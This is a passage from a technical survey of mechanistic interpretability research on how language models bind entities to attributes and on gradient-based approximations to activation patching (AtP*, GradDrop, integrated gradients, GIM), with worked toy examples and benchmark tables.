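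They also found a task that doesn't use binding IDs. They gave Tulu-13b two labelled options, such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. Copying just the state at the end of each option's text from a prompt with the labels swapped reversed almost all the answers, although the copied tokens were identical. A shared tag couldn't have caused this, since the options were in the same order in both prompts. The state at the end of each option seems to store its label directly.

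### The lookback mechanism

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gave a more detailed account of how such tags guide attention. In what the paper calls a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the position where the model will need the payload. The pointer helps form the query and the address helps form the key, so the two match, and the head's OV circuit brings the payload to the pointer's position.

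Prakash and colleagues used test stories with two characters. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to output what a character believes a container holds. The researchers proposed that the model tags characters, containers and drinks as first or second and then performs two lookbacks. If the question is about Carla and the cup, the tags "second character" and "second container" retrieve the tag "second drink", which then retrieves the word "coffee".

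To test the proposal, they wrote it as a causal model, an explicit algorithm whose variables include the pointers, addresses and payloads, and compared it with Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

1. Run the algorithm on a base story, but give one variable its value from a donor story, and record the answer.
2. Patch the language model's activations at the place that should hold this variable, using the same two stories.
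3. Repeat this for many pairs of stories and count how often the two answers agree. This is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The clearest experiment tested the pointer to the drink. The donor story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks, so Carla's cup came first and held tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's residual stream from this story into the base story, where the answer was "coffee". When they patched between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", the first drink in the base story. When they patched after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

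The important result is the answer "beer", which was wrong for both prompts. The patch can't have copied it, because the donor story didn't contain it. If the model had looked up the drink by Carla's name, it would still have retrieved "coffee". The patched state must have contained something like "first drink", which the model then used to retrieve a word from the base story.

Prakash and colleagues also used learned subspaces, but replacing the full state had the same effect, so the result doesn't depend on a trained direction that might have created its own effect.

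Another experiment shows that the effect of a patch depends on which states are frozen. The experimenters patched in the states at the characters and containers from a story with the reverse order. When they patched between layers 20 and 34 and froze the states at the drinks to their base values, the model gave the other drink. Without freezing, the answer usually didn't change. Their account predicts this second result, because the new tags reach both the address and the pointer, which still match. The toy head behaved in the same way when its query and keys changed together.

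Some stories also stated whether one character could see the other's actions. Replacing only the sentence that stated this changed the answer between layers 10 and 23, and replacing only the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both were replaced. This would be expected if the model needs a matching address and pointer, since each patch alone supplies only one of them.

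### Does the pointer change attention?

These experiments patched the residual stream. It supplies keys and values at an earlier position, and at the last position it passes directly to later layers. Prakash and colleagues' test of the first lookback's address illustrates the problem. Their donor prompt had the same two sentences in reverse order, and they copied the states at "beer" and "coffee" to the same words in the original prompt. The answer changed from one drink to the other when they patched between layers 33 and 38.

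Changing either the keys or the values in this lookback could have produced that result. Suppose the question is about Carla's cup. Patching only the keys would make the last position attend to "beer", which came second in the donor, and retrieve its base tag, "first drink". If only the values were patched, the last position would still attend to "coffee" but retrieve the donor's tag for coffee, which is also "first drink". In both cases, the second lookback would then retrieve "beer". Patching the keys and values separately would show whether each works as the account predicts.

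The experiment that produced "beer" has a narrower gap. The last position must have read "beer" from the base story, but it could have read both drinks and their tags, and a later feedforward block could have chosen the one that matched the pointer. Controlling the last position's attention from the patched layer onwards would distinguish the two explanations:

| Experiment | If the pointer redirects attention | If the model reads both drinks and chooses later |
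|---|---|---|
| Patch the last position and recompute everything | beer | beer |
| Patch it but freeze the base run's attention patterns | coffee | beer |
| Leave it unpatched but copy in the patched run's attention patterns | beer | coffee |

Replacing only the queries of the heads that retrieve the drink would then show which heads the pointer acts through.

Prakash and colleagues' main experiments include none of these controls, but they compared the directions that carry the pointer with each head's query weights and found that heads in later layers read strongly from those directions. This shows that the heads could use the pointer, but it doesn't show that their attention shifts when the pointer changes.

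### What happens with twenty pairs

Most of this evidence comes from texts with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues extended the tests to 20 groups of entities in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They patched the last token's residual stream at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, using donors like the one in the four-pair example.

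Positional lookup accounted for nearly all answers when the donor's question concerned the first or last group. For groups in the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in Gemma-2-2B. Many other answers came from groups close to the predicted one, as if the position signal were blurred. For the rest, the models relied on lexical and reflexive lookup. The lexical signal was stronger when the answer was the last entity in its group. When the answer came first, the reflexive signal was stronger, as expected, since the key at the answer can't contain the words that follow it.

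These results are compatible with the earlier ones because in a text with two pairs, each pair is either first or last, so order tags alone can give nearly perfect results. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the number of groups from 3 to 20 and found that positional lookup in the middle of the list weakened as the list got longer. To check that this wasn't an effect of text length, they padded shorter lists with filler sentences to the length of the 20-group list. The pattern still depended mainly on the number of groups.

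They also ran the control with an answer that doesn't occur in the base prompt. Patching at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model output that answer, but patching one layer later did. The earlier state therefore held a pointer to the answer, not the answer itself. The later result also rules out the explanation that the model doesn't output words absent from the prompt.

### A causal model of the mixture

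Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts how the model will divide its probability among the possible answers. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals select. The logit of the answer in group i is then

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ) + w_lex(i_L) · [i = i_L] + w_ref(i_R) · [i = i_R]

The brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ depends on where i_P is in the list. So the lexical and reflexive signals each favour a single group, while the positional signal favours the group at i_P and, to a lesser degree, its neighbours.

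In the four-pair example, the three signals select pen, cup and map. Suppose the positional term adds 1 to pen, 0.6 to its two neighbours and 0.13 to hat, while the lexical term adds 2 to cup and the reflexive term adds 0.5 to map:

| Answer | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 2 | 0 | 2.60 | 0.66 |
| pen | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
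| map | 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| hat | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Without the lexical term, map would become the most likely answer, at 0.35, although the positional signal points to pen.

To fit the weights, the researchers ran 150 patches for each combination of the three selected groups. With 20 groups, this gave 8,000 average distributions, of which they used 70 per cent for training and half of the remainder for testing. They scored the predictions by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. These are the scores for Gemma-2-2B on sentences about musicians, their music and their instruments:

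| Causal model | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position selects only one group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position alone, selecting one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
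| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full model scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on a second task and in Qwen2.5-7B. The score compares average distributions, so 0.95 doesn't mean that the full model predicts 95 per cent of individual answers. Giving every group the same probability already scores about 0.5. Comparing the full model with the reduced models is more informative, since it shows that a purely positional account fails on long lists and that each of the three terms helps for at least some questions.

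Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula only to lists of 20, and the test combinations used the same 20 places as the training combinations, so the scores don't show how its accuracy changes as the number of entities grows. Their tests with 3 to 20 groups measured which mechanism controlled the answer, not how well the formula predicted the distribution. The fitted formula also can't be applied directly to a list of 10 or 40, because it has a separate lexical and reflexive weight for each of the 20 places.

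The researchers also inserted up to 500 tokens of filler between groups. In texts of about 10,000 tokens, the lexical signal weakened and the position signal became almost useless for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. Here too, however, they measured the effects of patches and did not refit the formula.

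### Testing the addresses

Patching the last token tests the pointers. In an appendix, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the addresses at the entities. In one base prompt, the pen is in box A, the ball is in box Q, and the question asks where the ball is. One donor prompt swaps the pen and the ball, so each box keeps its place but its contents change. If the model looks for the box that goes with "ball", copying the donor's states at "A" and "Q" into the base prompt at the same words should change the answer from Q to A. Another donor reverses the two clauses, which changes each box's place but not its contents.

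The results closely matched those from the last token. In Gemma-2-2B, the entities held the positional and lexical information that the model used in layers 12 to 19, and the reflexive information in layers 6 to 12. But these swaps also replaced whole residual-stream states, so they changed the keys and values together.

The researchers then prevented the last position from attending to the queried word in the question in layers 11 to 16, which reduced accuracy from 98 to 37 per cent. When they also blocked attention to the token after that word, accuracy fell to 8 per cent. For questions that rely on the reflexive signal, blocking the queried word's attention in layers 8 to 12 to its earlier occurrence and the token after that reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. For questions that rely on the lexical signal, accuracy was still 90 per cent when the queried word couldn't attend to any of the entities.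 These results support their claim that the model can form a lexical pointer from the question alone but has to fetch a reflexive one from the text.

Finally, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in a reflexive pointer and blocked attention from the last position to the word it selected. The model no longer gave that word. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, blocking had no effect. The pointer therefore depends on this attention link, which is the most direct evidence about attention in the three studies. But blocking a link removes whatever the head would have read through it. If the last position read all the answers and later layers chose one, blocking would still remove the chosen word. They did not freeze the attention patterns, or patch queries or keys separately, so their experiments do not rule this out.

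### Work on binding in 2026

Some later studies come closer to isolating the QK circuit. Lee and colleagues decomposed the joint query-key space and found binding features in the queries and keys themselves. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests binding IDs at the final word, which names the entity whose attribute the model has to give, rather than at the listed pairs. The intervention subtracts the average vector for one pair and adds the average for the other, and the test uses names that did not contribute to the averages. This does not change the keys and values of the listed pairs, but the altered state still affects later layers by routes other than the query.

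*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) used path patching to study how models update what a box contains. It found a group of heads whose queries receive information from earlier heads, which directs their attention to the relevant earlier box. Just 38 of the model's 672 heads were enough to recover most of the behaviour. One of the paths was active in some models but not in Gemma-9B after pruning, so the full circuit varies between models.

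The words around an entity can also matter in two ways, which *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) tries to separate. They might contain information from which the model can recover the answer, or they might affect how strongly the last position attends to the entity. To tell which applies to Bob's pen, an experimenter could block attention to the words around "pen" and measure the last position's attention to "pen" itself. If that attention falls, and restoring its original pattern over the unblocked tokens brings back the answer, the surrounding words were directing attention to "pen". If the answer is still wrong after the pattern is restored, the model also needed information those words contained.

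## Estimating query and key patches from gradients

Patching queries and keys separately takes one run of the model per patch. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, a prompt of 100 tokens produces 102,400 queries, and an experimenter who doesn't yet know which heads matter can't patch every query on many prompts. Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching as a faster substitute. It estimates the effects of all these patches at once.

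### A first-order estimate

Let n be any activation, such as a query, and let m(n) be the metric as a function of that activation, with everything downstream recomputed. A first-order Taylor expansion around the base value gives

m(n_donor) − m(n_base) ≈ (n_donor − n_base) · ∇m(n_base)

The left side is the exact effect of the patch. The estimate assumes that the gradient ∇m stays constant from the base value to the donor value. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass from the metric gives the gradients for every activation in the base run. These three passes are enough to estimate the effects of any number of patches on that pair of prompts.

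Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the same idea to edges, the connections between an earlier component u and a later component v:

estimate for u→v = (o_u(donor) − o_u(base)) · ∇_v m

Here o_u is the output of u, and ∇_v m is the gradient at the input of v. If v is the query input of a head, the expression estimates the result of path patching u into that query. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, u could be an S-inhibition head and v the query input of a name mover.

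Syed and colleagues scored every edge this way and kept those with the largest absolute scores. They compared the result with circuits that researchers had found by hand for three tasks, and with ACDC, an automated search that removes edges one by one using exact patches. Edge attribution patching recovered the published circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks, but its individual scores were much less accurate. In a small model that completes Python docstrings, the scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects and were about twice as large on average. Syed and colleagues examined the worst cases by moving an edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial rate overestimated the total change.

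This method doesn't work with some metrics, including the commonly used KL divergence between the output distributions of the patched and unpatched models. In the unpatched run, this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and every estimate is zero too.

### Saturation in the toy head

In the toy head, the donor query (0, 6) moves the attention from A to B and changes the metric by −3.970. To estimate this effect, we need to know how the metric depends on each score. The derivatives of softmax are

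∂a_j/∂s_j = a_j (1 − a_j),  ∂a_k/∂s_j = −a_k a_j for k ≠ j

If r_j is the metric per unit of attention to position j, then m = Σ_j a_j r_j, and the chain rule gives

∂m/∂s_j = a_j (r_j − m)

A score therefore has a large gradient only if its position already has some attention and supplies something different from the head's current output.

| Position | Weight a_j | r_j − m | Gradient of the score | Change in score | Estimated effect |
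|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9951 | 0.015 | 0.0147 | −6 | −0.088 |
| B | 0.0025 | −3.985 | −0.0098 | +6 | −0.059 |
| C | 0.0025 | −1.985 | −0.0049 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0 | | −0.147 |

The estimate of −0.147 has the right sign but is 27 times too small. A has nearly all the attention, so the metric already almost equals what A contributes, and a small change in A's score barely affects it. Attention to B would change the metric a lot, but B's weight is so small that a slightly higher score barely increases that weight. Both gradients would grow steeply if the query moved partway towards the donor's. Starting from the donor run doesn't help, because there the softmax is saturated on B and the estimate for restoring the base query is only +0.147.

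Edge estimates have the same weakness. Suppose again that two earlier heads each contribute (3, 0) to the query and nothing in the donor. The estimate for removing either contribution is −0.044, but the exact effect is −0.257. Because first-order estimates are additive, the estimate for removing both doubles to −0.088, but the exact effect is −1.985, much larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

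### Recomputing the softmax

Since the model's softmax is cheap to compute, there is little reason to approximate it. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, proposed recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for what comes after them. For queries, their method, AtP*, works like this:

1. Run the donor prompt and save its queries.
2. Run the base prompt, save its keys and attention weights, and compute the gradient of the metric with respect to each weight.
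3. Combine each donor query with the base keys and apply softmax to get the new weights.
4. Multiply the change in each weight by its gradient and add up the results.

In the toy head, the new query lowers A's weight by 0.9926 and raises B's by the same amount. The metric's gradients with respect to these weights are 2 and −2, so the corrected estimate is −3.970. This estimate is exact because the metric is linear in the attention weights, so its gradients with respect to them are constant.

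In a full model, the head's output passes through normalisation, feedforward blocks and the softmax of later heads before it affects the metric, and the correction still approximates all of these steps as linear. Changing the metric alone is enough to make the correction inexact. If the toy metric is a logit difference between two possible answers and we instead measure the log probability of the right one, the patch lowers it by 1.985, from −0.129 to −2.114. The corrected estimate of this change is only −0.480, because the log probability of a confident answer changes slowly at first. Kramár and colleagues used log probability in their main tests and noted that the logit difference might suit attribution patching better.

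A key takes more work than a query because every later position attends to it. For each key, the method works out the new attention weights at all these positions, multiplies the changes by the gradients and adds up the products. Doing this directly takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. However, replacing one key changes only one score in each row of the attention pattern. If the weight on that position changes from a to a′, all the other weights in the row are multiplied by (1 − a′)/(1 − a), so the method doesn't have to recompute each row. Kramár and colleagues give a version that takes time proportional to the square of the length, as ordinary attention does. The corrections for all queries and keys together take less computation than two forward passes.

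### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching also misses components whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component's direct effect on the output is 1 and its indirect effect through later layers is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose a model has ten layers and a component's whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The sum is 1.08. GradDrop divides this by nine instead of ten, to make up for the pass that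 blocked the component's own layer, which gives 0.12, close to the true 0.1.

Cancellation may not account for all the cases that GradDrop fixes. Among feedforward neurons in Pythia-12B, the three most serious misses that it corrected had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect to cancel, though several indirect effects could have cancelled one another. GradDrop is also the part of AtP* that takes the most compute, since it adds about one backward pass per layer.

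### Finding the important queries and keys

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated the query, key, value and output of each head at each position as separate components, and ran other tests on single feedforward neurons. Some tests used a single pair of prompts, such as one that ends with "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" and another about Beijing and China. Others used 120 pairs of indirect-object sentences, prompts that call for "a" or "an", or two unrelated passages of ordinary text.

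They measured what they called the cost of verified recall. The experimenter ranks all components by estimated effect, then patches each in that order to measure its true effect, until the K components with the largest true effects have been found. The cost is the total number of forward passes, including those for the estimates. Patching corrects any overestimates. An important component with a very low estimate is a bigger problem, since the experimenter may have to patch thousands of others before reaching it.

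Attribution patching needed fewer passes than any of the alternatives, including patching components in random order or in groups. The softmax correction reduced the number of passes further. On the Barcelona prompt in Pythia-12B, many of the components that plain attribution patching had missed were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a lot, as expected if saturation was the cause. The correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. Finding only 90 per cent of the top components took considerably fewer passes, so the remaining misses were few. The methods did only somewhat worse on the two unrelated passages.

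These tests compare ranks and don't measure how close the estimates are to the size of each effect, so a corrected estimate still isn't a substitute for the patch when the size matters.

Components with low estimates may still have large effects, so Kramár and colleagues also describe a way to bound those effects. They draw many random subsets of components and patch all the components in each subset together. For each component outside the top K, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. They then use a one-sided t-test to check whether they can rule out an effect of size θ or more. The smallest θ they can rule out for every component outside the top K is an upper bound on the effect of any of them, at the chosen confidence level. The bound assumes that effects roughly add up when several components are patched together.

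For attention components, Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP* on a single pair of prompts and the softmax correction alone on a larger set. Whether two effects cancel tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over prompts removes much of GradDrop's advantage. For neurons, they recommend plain attribution patching on a larger set. They are less sure that gradients work for whole layers, where ordinary patching is often feasible anyway.

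### Integrated gradients

Another way to deal with saturation is to measure the gradient at several points between the two runs instead of only at the start. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, a method that researchers first used to find out which inputs affect a prediction. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with edge attribution patching. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions, run the model on each blend and average the gradients:

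estimate for u→v = (o_u(donor) − o_u(base)) · (1/S) Σ_k ∇_v m(blend k)

Blend k is a weighted average of the two prompts' embeddings, with weight k/S on the base prompt and 1 − k/S on the donor. Hanna and colleagues used S = 5. Using blends also solves the problem with KL divergence, because its gradient is generally nonzero on them.

For the toy query patch, we can apply the same average directly to the query. Four of the five queries are mixtures such as (3.6, 2.4), where the softmax is far from saturated. The estimate is −3.930, within about 1 per cent of the exact effect.

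Blending whole prompts can give a very different answer, because the keys change along with the query. One example is the donor that has the query (0, 6) and the keys of A and B swapped, assuming that the query and keys both change in proportion to the blend. Moving the query towards the donor's shifts attention to B during the first half of the path, but back to A during the second half, when the keys have mostly changed places. The integrated gradient for the query is therefore exactly 0, although patching the query alone changes the metric by −3.970.

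The result of 0 follows from a property of integrated gradients called completeness, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines as the attributions adding up to the difference between the two predictions. The donor attends to A just as the base does, so there is no difference to divide between the query and the keys. To predict a query patch, an experimenter should therefore use prompt pairs that change only the query, or interpolate the query by itself. Interpolating each activation separately takes much more compute, because one set of backward passes no longer covers the whole model.

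Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 Small. For each circuit, they replaced the activations along all edges outside it with those from corrupted prompts and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Integrated gradients matched or beat plain attribution patching on every task. The largest differences were in subject-verb agreement and in naming the category a word belongs to. For agreement, plain attribution patching missed the essential edge from the embeddings to the first feedforward block, and its circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. On indirect-object sentences, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 of the model's logit difference, but circuits chosen by exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

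Integrated gradients found better circuits than plain attribution patching, but its errors in estimating the effects of individual patches were not consistently smaller. Its scores did correlate more closely with the exact effects, and it was better at identifying the 50 or so most important edges, which may be enough to explain the better circuits.

### Second-order corrections

The Taylor expansion also has a second-order term, which measures how the gradient itself changes along the patch. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add this term to the estimate:

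m(n_donor) − m(n_base) ≈ δ · ∇m + ½ δᵀHδ, with δ = n_donor − n_base

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. Computing it in full would be impractical for a large activation, but its product with δ takes only one additional backward pass. Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into K equal steps and apply the formula at each one, which reduces the error bound in proportion to 1/K². These are the results for the toy query patch:

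| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.147 |
| With second-order term | −0.937 |
| With second-order term, five steps | −3.961 |
| Integrated gradients, five points | −3.930 |
| Recomputed softmax | −3.970 |
| Exact patch | −3.970 |

The second-order term can also help identify unreliable first-order estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate, and treat a ratio near 1 as a sign that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the toy head, the ratio is 5.4, which correctly marks the estimate as unreliable, though the actual error is 26 times the estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging ratios above 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, this flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of the flags were correct.

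Zhang and Wang tested the correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
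| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |

In Pythia-410M, the change in the activations was too large for a single second-order step, and the correction doubled the error. On factual recall, every method still had large errors. The integrated gradients in this table interpolate one head at a time. Zhang and Wang estimated that this would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task in the larger models. With the same number of backward passes, integrated gradients and the five-step correction were about equally accurate.

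Zhang and Wang conclude from these experiments that the error comes mostly from the rest of the network, and that corrections based on the nearest nonlinearity, such as AtP*, can't remove it. Their evidence is that the curvature of a feedforward neuron's activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature of the metric. But they did not test AtP*, and their attention patches covered whole heads, whose outputs come after the softmax. A query or key patch has to pass through that softmax, which AtP* recomputes exactly instead of estimating its curvature. So AtP* probably still removes a large part of the error for queries and keys, and a second-order term for the later layers would probably remove some of the rest.

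### Redundant tokens

All these corrections try to reproduce the effect of an exact patch. But an exact patch of one key can itself give a misleading impression of what the head uses. Suppose a head gives scores of 4, 4 and 0 to three tokens, and attention to the first two raises the metric by 2 per unit while attention to the third does nothing. Masking a token removes it from the softmax:

| Masked tokens | Weights | Metric | Change |
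|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495, 0.495, 0.009 | 1.982 | – |
| First | 0, 0.982, 0.018 | 1.964 | −0.018 |
| Second | 0.982, 0, 0.018 | 1.964 | −0.018 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −1.982 |

When we mask one useful token, softmax shifts nearly all of its attention to the other, which supplies the same thing. Each token therefore seems irrelevant by itself, although the output depends entirely on having at least one of them. The gradient is misleading for the same reason. For both useful tokens, r_j − m is only 0.018, so the gradient with respect to each score is 0.009, even though neither attention weight is near one.

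Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. It differs from the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit because the compensation happens inside a single head, before any later component responds. They prove that the gradient with respect to an attention score approaches zero whenever all the positions that receive noticeable attention have the same effect on the output per unit of attention weight.

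They also looked for such cases in trained models. They took the 1 per cent of attention weights with the largest contributions to the output, and counted a case when at least two positions had a weight above 0.01 and nearly equal effects per unit of weight. Every input contained such cases, averaging between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

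This problem affects keys more than queries. A key patch changes the score of only one source position, so attention can shift to a redundant token, whereas a query patch changes all the scores together. If a donor query lowers both useful scores from 4 to 0, the metric falls by 0.649, and AtP* would give exactly this result. To detect redundant keys, an experimenter has to patch them as a group, but AtP* and the bound on missed components both concern the effects of single patches.

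### Changing the backward pass

To detect redundant tokens with gradients, Edin and colleagues changed how the gradient passes back through the model. Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), has three parts. The first recomputes the attention weights for the backward pass after dividing all the scores by a temperature of 2, which spreads the attention more evenly. In the example, the weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063. Using them in the gradient formula raises the gradient of each useful score from 0.009 to 0.059. We can compare what the two gradients predict when the scores fall from 4 to 0:

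| Scores lowered | Exact effect | Ordinary gradient | Softened gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.017 | −0.036 | −0.237 |
| Both | −0.649 | −0.072 | −0.475 |

The softened gradient comes much closer to the joint effect, but it greatly overestimates the effect of changing one score. Edin and colleagues intended this because they assume that a change earlier in the model will affect all the interacting scores together, though they acknowledge that this may be false for some inputs and patches.

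The second part treats the scale factor in layer normalisation as a constant. The third part divides the gradient by two wherever the model multiplies two activations, including queries and keys, because both depend on the same residual stream. Suppose x = 3, the query is 4x = 12, the key is 5x = 15 and the score is their product, 180. Setting x to zero lowers the score by 180, but multiplying the gradient by the change in x predicts a drop of 360, because it counts the full effect through both the query and the key. Halving the gradient corrects the predicted drop to 180.

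This halving is a mistake for a patch that replaces only the query. Setting the query to zero while keeping the key also lowers the score by 180, which the ordinary gradient predicts correctly, while GIM would predict 90. Edin and colleagues concede that a component may contribute more to one side than to the other, which makes dividing by two too crude.

They tested each part by leaving it out, though only in an experiment that ranked the tokens of the input. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction suffers when the highest-ranked tokens are removed, and sufficiency how much it suffers when only those tokens remain. Averaging their results over 30 combinations of model and dataset gives

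| Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary softmax gradient | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Normalisation not held constant | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| No halving | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Of GIM's three changes, the softened softmax makes by far the smallest difference. Most of GIM's advantage in this experiment comes from the other two, although self-repair may be common.

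### Comparing methods by the circuits they find

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares these methods by the circuits they produce. A method scores all the edges in a model, and the benchmark builds nine circuits from the highest-scoring ones, containing between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the edges. All other edges get their activations from a counterfactual prompt. The faithfulness of a circuit is

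f = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

where m is the logit difference. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe the two summary scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so 0 is best. Edin and colleagues report these CPR scores, with the first four columns covering the indirect-object task:

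| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | – | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients, blended activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 2.07 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 3.20 | 2.08 | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 3.54 | 2.54 | 2.13 |

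GIM has the highest average CPR, and integrated gradients clearly improve on plain attribution patching. But a CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, which can happen when they leave out components that work against that answer. A method can therefore raise its score by separating helpful edges from harmful ones, as well as by explaining what the model does. On CMD, which penalises circuits for exceeding the full model as well as for falling short of it, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients.

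On Qwen-2.5, GIM and both versions of integrated gradients produced better circuits than exact patching of single edges did, so exact patching isn't the upper limit in this comparison. A circuit is a set of edges, and the edges with the largest individual effects don't necessarily form the best set, especially where some are redundant.

The CMD scores from Arad and colleagues' shared task vary more from task to task. With blended inputs, integrated gradients reduced CMD on the indirect-object task in Qwen-2.5 from 0.15 to 0.02. In Llama-3.1, they increased it from 0.09 to 0.14 on simple multiple-choice questions and from 0.18 to 0.22 on difficult science questions. Several entries improved on the baselines without a new gradient formula. One team resampled the training data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, and another averaged the scores of several methods.

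The ranking changes when methods are judged by how closely they estimate the exact effect of each component. Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimated the effects of single attention heads significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2's indirect-object task, its error was 54.7 per cent, compared with 18.1 per cent for the plain method. This is consistent with the benchmark results, because GIM estimates what happens when several things change together. The softened gradient overestimated the effect of changing one score in the example with two redundant tokens for the same reason.

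Neither comparison isolates queries and keys, because the benchmark evaluates circuits that span the whole model and Zhang and Wang patched complete heads. The tests by Kramár and colleagues therefore remain the most direct evidence about which estimates to use for a QK circuit. The models they tested date from 2023 and have at most 12 billion parameters, and newer architectures may behave differently.

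An experimenter can also check the estimates on the model being studied. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) describes Guided-AP, which patches a few components exactly and uses the median error to correct the estimates for the others. When there are many prompts of the same type, it estimates each component's typical error from the first few prompts and uses it to select which components to patch exactly on the rest. Patching some queries and keys exactly would also show whether the softmax correction is accurate enough, or whether later layers distort the estimates too much.

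## Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Gradients can estimate how much a query patch would change the answer, but they don't show which properties of the two tokens made the query match the key. To find those properties, a researcher can write the residual stream at each position as a sum of interpretable features and then multiply out the attention score. Each term pairs a feature at the reading position with a feature at the source position. Kamath and colleagues developed this method, which they call QK attribution, to fill a gap in an earlier one.

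### What frozen attention leaves out

The earlier method produces attribution graphs, which describe how a model arrived at one answer. Each graph's nodes are the features active on the prompt, and its edges measure how strongly one feature influenced another in a later layer. To make influence easy to define, Anthropic's researchers froze the attention patterns. When the attention weights a_ij are constant, a head's output, Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j, is linear in the residual stream, so each feature's share of the output is a simple product.

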